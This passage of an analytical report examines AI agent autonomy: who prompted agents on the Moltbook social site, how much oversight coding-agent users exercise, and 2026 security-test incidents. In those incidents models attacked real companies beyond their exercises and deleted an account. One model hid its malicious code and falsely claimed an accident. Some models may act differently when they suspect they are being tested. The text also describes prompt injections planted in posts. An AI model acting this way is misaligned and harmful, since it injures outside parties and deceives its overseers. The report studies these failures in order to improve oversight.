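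The dates of the shutdown are also doubtful. Li says the site was down for 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. Lewis quotes a post from 2 February, when the site was supposedly down, and Li's data include comments from that day. Li also says elsewhere that scheduled agents resumed before their human operators did, which is the reverse of the main claim. Li finished the paper in less than three weeks, with much help from AI coding tools, and warns that errors may remain. The paper is still the most ambitious attempt to answer the question, and Li's suspicion about the famous posts may well be right. But 54.8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of accounts that had people prompting them.

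By Li's account, every agent needed a person to log it in again after the shutdown, whether its coefficient was 0.1 or 2. Even an agent that had chosen all its own topics and words for a week would have been unable to post until its owner noticed the problem and logged it back in. Of 629 accounts that Li had classed as autonomous early on, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study. Li thinks many were experiments that their owners had abandoned.

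### Instructions from the site

People other than the owners also influenced the agents. A typical Moltbook agent regularly downloaded a checklist from the site and carried it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in archived copies of this checklist and two other instruction files, and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each change.

Limits on new agents took effect on 8 February, and the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4. When the site rewrote the checklist around 1 March and told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48 per cent. Gentle encouragement had much less effect. The instructions had long recommended voting for good posts, but agents mostly ignored this, and votes for comments rose only slightly after voting became part of the checklist. Other things were happening on the site, so not every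 change is due to the files, but the sharp fall in first-day actions is hard to explain otherwise.

Li's method can't detect this kind of influence. It classifies an agent that follows Moltbook's checklist punctually as autonomous, even though the site's staff wrote the checklist. The checklist is also a possible source of common-cause failure, because whoever controls it can give new instructions to every agent that downloads it.

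Some habits didn't change with the files. Agents flattered one another and used the same vocabulary in every community, and most never returned to the discussions they had started. Zerhoudi and colleagues reasonably attribute these habits to the models, though a proper test would run different models with the same instructions.

### Ideas that passed between agents

Agents did influence each other at least a little. Lewis traces the spread of the word *isnād*, which in Islamic scholarship means the chain of people who handed down a saying of the Prophet. An agent called AI-Noon, which assisted a Muslim household in Singapore, described the practice on 29 January as an early form of error correction. Another agent, eudaemon_0, began using AI-Noon's religious vocabulary within hours, and later applied the idea of *isnād* to checking who had written and audited the add-ons that agents install.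 By 8 February, other accounts had used the word in 4,618 posts and comments, and more than two-thirds of these named neither agent.

It is very unlikely that a person was typing eudaemon_0's comments, since it once published two of more than 700 characters each within a thousandth of a second. But people supplied much of the material. The household had built its religious traditions into AI-Noon's settings, and eudaemon_0's regular job was to develop a security tool for its owner. Some of the 4,618 uses may be spam or the result of prompts, and an agent can repeat a word without changing its behavior.

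Most exchanges were shallower than this. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with at least 22 per cent on human networks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) analysed some 185,000 active agents and found patterns familiar from human communities, such as a few very popular posts and attention that fades with time. These findings are compatible because a post can become popular without mutual interaction.

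### Hidden operators in a robotics laboratory

Moltbook resembles an older kind of show, the robot demonstration. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a researcher's year in a robotics laboratory. At one public demonstration, a speaker asked a humanoid robot for a hug and it hugged him. Out of the audience's sight, an operator with a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. At a robot race, two engineers supported the frame that would catch the robot if it fell, and two more steered. The camera operator stayed close to the team but filmed only the robot.

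The article concludes that machine autonomy is "a performance" that depends on hidden workers, a view close to the relational accounts of agency. That describes the hug well, but the article also cites Waymo's remote staff, who answer queries from cars that drive themselves. Most Moltbook agents were probably more like the car than the robot. Somebody set them up and perhaps gave them a subject, but a model wrote the sentences. The closest parallel to the camera operator is the person who shared a screenshot of a post without the prompt that produced it.

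### Manifestos and malicious posts

A safety analyst who took the manifestos at face value would look for hostility in the models. If people had asked for the manifestos, retraining a model to be friendlier might make it refuse such requests, but it wouldn't stop people from dictating the text or using another model. It would be more useful to secure the database, verify accounts and limit how many agents one person can run. The analyst might also report a marketing campaign as a dangerous new tendency in AI.

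The agents were really reading the posts, and some had access to their owners' files and passwords, so an analyst who dismissed the whole site as theatre because of the 17,000 owners would be making the opposite mistake. The Simula Research Laboratory, cited by Li, found prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack an agent that reads them, in 2.6 per cent of content. A malicious post is equally dangerous to an agent whether a person or another agent wrote it. The site's low rate of conversation does not protect agents, because an agent only has to read the post once.

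To find out who was behind a particular post, an investigator would need the harness's log, which can show what the agent was told just before it wrote. Public timestamps are a poor substitute. To measure how reliable they are, researchers could run a few hundred agents of their own, prompting half by hand and letting timers trigger the rest, and check how often Li's thresholds sort them correctly. Li suggests an experiment of this kind.

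Owners can protect their agents without waiting for the result. On Moltbook, for example, eudaemon_0 recommended having a separate agent with no passwords read the site and pass on only a summary. The summary could still contain a planted instruction, so the main agent shouldn't be able to do anything drastic in response to it.

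## Coding agents: how much independence people grant them

The researchers who studied Moltbook had to guess from timestamps whether a person had prompted an agent. Companies that sell coding agents have better evidence, because their logs record prompts, approvals and interruptions. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from such logs in 2026. These figures allow a fair test of the view that autonomy is a real and useful measure of what an agent does, because people who hold that view have said fairly exactly what they mean.

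### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents into five levels by what the user has to do. It illustrates every level with the same example, an agent that helps someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries and summarises on request |
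| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work; the user can edit the plan and take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works; the user comments and can pause it, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work; the user approves or refuses what it proposes |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does the work; the user watches |

The model, tools and computer are the same in every row. Feng, McDonald and Zhang conclude that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from capability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency. A developer worried about a payments agent can reduce its autonomy by adding a check-in or its agency by taking away a tool, and the two changes guard against different failures.

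This is a good reason to keep the word "autonomy". These levels describe what a product's user is expected to do. They don't rank a machine's general ability or imply that it can cope alone, so they are less open to the criticism from Bradshaw and colleagues, who called the usefulness of numbered levels a myth. A safety analyst should want to know if an agent moves from level 3 to level 5, because its user is then no longer expected to comment on its plans.

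The "user" in this scheme is whoever makes the request, which may be another AI agent. A coding agent that submits every change to a second agent for approval is at level 4 even if no person reviews the changes. The paper proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. These certificates would have to state whether the approver is a person.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose assessing an agent without running it, by scoring its orchestration code, which is part of the harness, for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it receives. They treat autonomy as real and measurable, but look for evidence of it outside the model.

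### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At the second level the model picks between two paths, at the third it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth it decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. People control less at each level, and at the highest they no longer decide which functions exist.

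Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people rise as people give up more control. A model that states something false can mislead a reader, who may notice. If the same model selects tools, the same error may lead it to choose the wrong one, and over many steps each error can cause others. An outsider who hijacks an agent can make it leak confidential data, then use the data to find more victims. They grant that autonomy also has benefits, for example when an agent helps a blind person on a busy staircase. They think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk, and that nobody should build fully autonomous ones, which they define as able to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints".

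Constraints matter a great deal for coding agents, which write and run new code all day. The same model has far fewer constraints with an unrestricted command line than in a sealed copy of a project. Whether a coding agent is "fully autonomous" in this sense therefore depends largely on its harness and permissions. That doesn't weaken the argument, since people can give up control by removing a restriction as well as by installing a better model. But the paper supports its claim with reasoning about values and examples, and doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy.

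### What Anthropic's logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets. One comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's public interface. The sample covers many more kinds of agent, but Anthropic could only examine the calls individually.

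In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

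Claude Code normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did it in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

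This is plausible, but the heaviest users may have been different from the start. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before that.

Anthropic had Claude judge the risk and human involvement of each tool call from its context. Claude estimated that 73 per cent of the calls had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's staff checked by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but that it sometimes saw a person where there was none. The 73 per cent is therefore an upper limit. The estimated share of calls with a human in the loop was 67 per cent for highly complex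 tasks and 87 per cent for the simplest.

The 0.8 per cent is still about 8,000 calls in the sample, and a share of calls is not a share of tasks. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls per task would take an irreversible step in

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55,

or more than half of its tasks. In reality they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as customer service. It is also hard to judge from a single call whether someone can undo it. Lemkin's deleted database was recoverable because Replit had kept an earlier version, which the delete command itself would not have shown.

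Anthropic also scored groups of similar calls for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Routine system monitoring scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores don't necessarily contradict Mitchell and colleagues' claim that risk increases with autonomy, because people may be giving agents more freedom where mistakes do less harm. To test the claim, researchers would have to give an agent more freedom on the same task and see whether harm increased.

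### Three influences on the same figure

Anthropic concludes that the autonomy agents exercise is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Turn lengths illustrate this, because any of the three can change them. A user can turn on automatic approval, and the company can change the default setting or run the model faster. Anthropic sells a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to about 18 minutes without making the agent less independent.

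The model also affects how independently a coding agent works, because it decides when to stop. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, 35 per cent were to offer the user a choice of approaches, which a more decisive model might not need to do. Another 12 per cent were to request missing credentials or access, which reflects the agent's limited self-sufficiency.

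The study has other limits, most of which Anthropic states. It covers one company's models over a few months, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting most of the underlying data. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests. Customers might also review an agent's work afterwards, where Anthropic can't see it, so the agent would look more independent than it is.

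### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a much larger number. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the interpretation that an agent can now work alone for 27 hours.

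In METR's standard method, people attempt the tasks first, and their times show how hard each one is. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1. The model then succeeds on half of the 8-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the 2-hour tasks and only 20 per cent of the 32-hour tasks. For 99 per cent success, the formula gives tasks of about five minutes, but METR has too few tasks to estimate such high reliability properly.

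METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast would finish 4 hours and 49 minutes of human work in about 41 minutes. Anthropic contrasts METR's estimate with its own longest turns, which last about 42 minutes. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, but takes them to suggest that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. At least for the longest turns, the difference in units could explain the whole gap.

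The time horizon also doesn't measure how little support an agent needs. METR chooses a harness for each model and supplies self-contained tasks with clear instructions. Its staff restart runs when the infrastructure breaks and check whether the model has cheated. An evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. This support is reasonable, since a broken server isn't evidence about a model's skill, but a deployer would have to provide much of it themselves. METR (2026) also notes that none of the tasks involve back-and-forth with a person. An agent that needs half as many interventions may not save half the labour, because its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

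Results also depend on the kind of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. That ratio depends on how Naam matched models to scores, but a smaller gap would still be unsurprising, because everyday research is less tidy than a benchmark.

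The time horizon remains a good measure of how models are improving. It also gives a rough idea of how much work a person might face when taking over from an agent. If the agent fails near the end of a 27-hour task, that person may have to understand or redo several days' work.

### More work per instruction

More recent usage data show people giving agents larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code. Among people with personal accounts, the share who asked at least once for work that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. A model estimated these durations from a small sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The figures count what people asked for, whether or not the agent succeeded.

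The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day, which is possible because several agents run at once. Someone at that level who spent eight hours only checking the agents could give each hour of agent work less than seven minutes of attention. OpenAI's staff are far from typical, and about two-thirds of outside users never ran two agents at once during the week that Johnston and colleagues examined.

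Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A single autonomy score would average the two figures, even though mistakes about the goal and mistakes in the code need different remedies.

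The number of actions an agent takes per prompt also varies with the user's expertise. A novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve, and the difference persisted when Anthropic compared similar work and the same family of models. Experts can probably describe a larger job precisely enough for the agent to carry on with it, so part of the agent's apparent independence comes from the user's knowledge of what to ask for.

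### Approval without much checking

None of these figures measure whether the people overseeing the agents are paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Users could be checking every prompt closely and still approve that many, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. A better test of attention is how often they refuse the requests they should refuse.

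*Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by the software vendor Unless, relays figures from Anthropic showing that human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, using both would let through about 95 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, compared with 110 for the automated check alone, so human review would add very little. Anthropic published the figures when it made automatic checking the default, so it had a reason to want the automated check to do well. But the comparison also makes Anthropic's own permission prompts look bad, and human review would still perform poorly if its true catch rate were twice as high.

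An agent whose user approves nearly everything is at level 4 by design but close to level 5 in practice. The five levels describe the job the designers gave the user, not whether the user is doing it.

Other, weaker evidence supports this. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved some kinds of action without a close look. They may check the finished code but miss a command that sent a file elsewhere. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey in which 47 per cent of engineers and managers said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. When the same model writes and reviews the code, it may well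 miss the same error both times.

### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this happens. The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about its current state. They still have to take over when it fails, usually when the work is hardest, and better automation can leave them less prepared to do so.

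*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" by reducing both attention and skill. Users lose attention because they have to pursue a goal while following a rapid stream of plans and tool calls and judging each request, and usually nothing goes wrong. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A break can restore attention but not skill, which fades more slowly through lack of practice and which beginners may never acquire.

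They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads well, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries will then make problems harder to notice. A company could test this hypothesis by checking whether approval ratings still match an independent review of the work.

The evidence for lost attention is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings that show reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising a coding agent. They also cite users' own accounts of losing concentration, which can't show a lasting decline. Coding agents have been in wide use for only a year or two, so there are almost no long-term studies of the people who supervise them.

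*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compares 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as Bainbridge's argument would predict. But the same happened among 228 developers on projects without agent activity, so agents probably weren't the main cause. Testing improved slightly after agents arrived. The comparison group may have used AI tools that left no trace in the records, which would hide an effect, but simple before-and-after figures aren't enough to show that agents caused the change in reviews.

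### The experienced user who interrupts

Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt agents nearly twice as often as beginners, whereas we would expect them to interrupt less if supervising agents made people passive. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. It argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, and that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene when needed.

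The second half of this is persuasive, because requiring more clicks would probably produce more of the inattention that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The interruption rate supports the first half less strongly. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions were to give missing technical context or corrections. Others came from users who found Claude slow or excessive, or who had enough help to continue by themselves. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3 per cent of turns.

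A turn can also contain more work for some users than for others. Suppose a beginner's turn has five actions and an experienced user's has twelve, as in Anthropic's figures for novices and experts. If the beginner interrupts 5 per cent of turns and the experienced user 9 per cent, the experienced user interrupts more often per turn but less often per action, at 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions compared with the beginner's 1. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's two studies define experience differently, one by number of sessions and the other by apparent knowledge of the task. But it shows why the rise from 5 to 9 per cent isn't enough to tell whether people supervise more closely as they gain experience.

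Neither rate shows whether people interrupt at the right moments. A user could interrupt the agent ten times over the colour of a button and still miss the command that deletes the backups.

### Testing the person who approves

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing human reviewers with planted errors, much as the travel company could test its automated checkers. If a reviewer used to catch 18 out of 20 and now catches 9, the deployer has evidence of a problem before a real error gets through. The deployer could then give the reviewer a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate staff, and that reviewers may learn to look for planted errors and little else.

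Under their other proposals, people would make fewer but better decisions. The agent could finish a unit of work and present all the changes together, and software could check whatever doesn't need judgment. For a consequential action, the reviewer could write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. The reviewer should also be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the action, which is hard to arrange when the user is a developer with a deadline. Reviewers would regularly do some of the work without AI to preserve their skill.

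Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, they argue, while an agent asks permission to act partway through a plan the user may not have followed. Another objection is that better-aligned models will make close supervision unnecessary. Such models would cause fewer accidents, but they would also give reviewers less practice at catching them, which is Bainbridge's point. The automated check's 89 per cent is a good reason to let software handle routine approvals, but not to assume that the human reviewer will catch the other 11 per cent.

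Companies still rely on people to make planning decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Coding-agent users also mostly keep planning decisions for themselves. To make these decisions well, a manager needs reliable information about what the agents did, and the agents increasingly write the summaries. A deployer can have someone compare a random sample of those summaries with the raw logs, and give that person enough time to read them.

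## The 2026 cybersecurity tests: what the setup explains and what the model explains

Someone using a coding agent can interrupt it, but in the security tests that developers run before releasing a model, an agent may work for a day or longer without hearing from anyone. In several such tests in 2026, models went beyond the exercise and entered the computer systems of real organisations. These incidents are the strongest evidence that the surrounding system doesn't explain every failure, because researchers reran the tests with one part changed at a time, and changing the model often changed the result.

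The tests were mostly capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and a practice network, and has to break in and find a hidden piece of data called the flag. Since the model is told to break in, the concern is whether it also attacks systems outside the exercise.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also studied the first three in detail.

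| Model | Trouble inside the exercise | What the model did outside it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None known, apart from the open connection | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
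| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke its own target and could not end the task | Entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |

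Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them. The library removed the package within an hour. Opus 4.7 arguably did more harm, since it deleted a real user's account, but Anthropic is still most worried about Mythos 5 because of how it reasoned.

### What the setup contributed

In all four incidents, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. One outside partner built all the tests. Forkast identifies it as the testing company Irregular, and TechSpot attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic.

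The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that its released products use to block cyberattacks, as testers usually do to measure a model's full ability. Anthropic later ran those filters on the records of the three main incidents and found that they would have blocked all three.

Nobody stopped the runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The early Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic missed it in a first search of some 141,000 records and discovered it only in August. That model had tried to give up eight times, and each time a fault in the harness kept the task going. The internal research model had no way to give up either. When Anthropic replayed that model's run with a working way to give up, it did so every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

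Mythos 5 wasn't self-sufficient either. It needed accounts at outside services, whose ordinary sign-up checks held it up for most of the session.

In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. McKerchar agreed in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, and compared the incidents to an earlier OpenAI incident that he had called a containment story. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar point about a British test that month, finding the models' conduct unsurprising given an open internet connection and no safeguards. All three are right about prevention, since the same conduct on a properly sealed network would have harmed no outsiders.

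### What the model contributed

In September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, which had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now judged the conduct misaligned, meaning that the models had not acted as their developer intended. It found their reasoning biased, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and their conduct reckless, because they continued the task even when it could do harm.

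To test for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1 per cent. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the copies hadn't been told that they were in a simulation. But the original model also treated strange events, such as outside companies installing its package, as part of an elaborate exercise, and it never systematically checked whether the internet was real.

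Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It usually acknowledged that the company was real, but in 75 per cent of its answers it said it had permission to enter the company's systems. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in these four cases, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. This finding concerns the models' actions and doesn't mean that everything they said was frank. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Because Anthropic was investigating its own product, it has given METR access to the records for an independent review.

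### How a replay separates causes

The four incidents can't by themselves show how much the model mattered, because they involved different models in different situations. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment in July that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. A replay comes closer to one. Researchers take the record of a run up to a chosen moment, restart a model from there many times, and count what it does next. In longer replays, another program simulates the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reaches the real internet.

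Anthropic changed the model while keeping the record the same, and also edited the record while keeping the model the same. In each case, any consistent difference comes from the part it changed.

| Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The record, up to Mythos 5's decision to publish the package | The model | Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 and Opus 5 in all |
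| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said so more often, but its actions did not clearly change |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was live and real | It stopped using that route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems it could touch | It stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier |
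| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | The share of replays in which it engaged the system fell from about 69 to 23 per cent |

The setup can't easily explain the first row, since all three models faced the same record. But the models ranked differently at other points. At the point where the internal research model turned to its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Replays also place a model partway through another model's misconduct, which it might never have started itself.

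The fourth row shows that Mythos 5 usually obeyed a reminder it had just received, but often stopped obeying it after a few turns of its own activity. If a deployer states the limits only once, at the start of a 30-hour run, that instruction may therefore lose much of its effect as the run continues.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident in July 2026. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in ten of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

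This case involved concealment, unlike Anthropic's four. The Record reports that after a member of the public spotted the malicious code, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and claimed it had included the code by accident.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then but no longer is, and the safeguards were off. According to Cyber Daily, a configuration error left the tasks with no apparent solution. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need to be told.

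All seven models worked under broadly these conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 43 Mythos 5 runs, nine of which went out of scope. That is 21 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent of the other runs (one of 79). The setup alone can't explain a difference that large, though weaker models may have stayed in scope because they never got far enough to attack anyone outside it.

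UK AISI announced the results of its replays in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues give the details in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They started with the summary that a long-running agent keeps of its earlier work, and added as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 runs per model, with simulated responses.

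Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not lower its attack rate. It continued in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Preparing an attack counted as continuing. (A result of 25 attacks in 25 runs would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 89 per cent.) Yet after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition was therefore far more effective than information about the victim, but it did not always work. Replit's agent had similarly ignored a plain order to change nothing.

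Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios, to find out whether the incident was a fluke.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
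| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different explanations. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 might well have attacked in a setup with fewer obstacles.

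The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models have better dispositions or behave better when they think that researchers are examining their conduct. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought that nobody could be hurt.

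These rates also depend on who designs the simulation. In its own version of the exercise, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, but also in 31 per cent of Opus 5's and 33 per cent of Mythos 5.1's. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 came out worst in both studies, which is good evidence that it is more prone to harmful actions than the other models tested. But anyone who quotes a rate for Opus 5 needs to say which test it comes from. For the same reason, a deployer needs to retest an agent after changing one of its tools.

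### Why shares of the cause mislead

When harm needs both an open network and a reckless model, there is no good way to say what percentage of an incident was due to the setup and what percentage to the model. This table uses invented numbers to show why.

| Harmful runs per 100 (invented) | Sealed network | Open network |
|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 0 | 0 |
| Reckless model | 0 | 20 |

In the bottom-right cell, 20 runs in 100 do harm. Either sealing the network or replacing the model prevents all 20. The network and the model therefore each seem to be responsible for 100 per cent of the harm, and their shares add up to 200 per cent.

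An investigator could instead start from the top left and introduce the faults one at a time. If they open the network first, no harm occurs until they add the reckless model, so the model seems to have caused all the harm. In the opposite order, the network seems to have caused it all. Attributing half the harm to each would wrongly suggest that sealing the network leaves ten harmful runs.

A more useful question is how much harm each repair would prevent. Suppose that a tester leaves the network open by mistake in 1 test out of 50, and runs 10,000 tests with the reckless model. About 200 tests will have an open network, and the model will do harm in 40 of those. Halving the configuration mistakes would reduce the 40 to 20, and so would using a model half as likely to do harm when the network is open. Doing both would reduce it to 10. Whichever repair is made first prevents 20 harmful runs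 and the other prevents 10 more, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the reduction.

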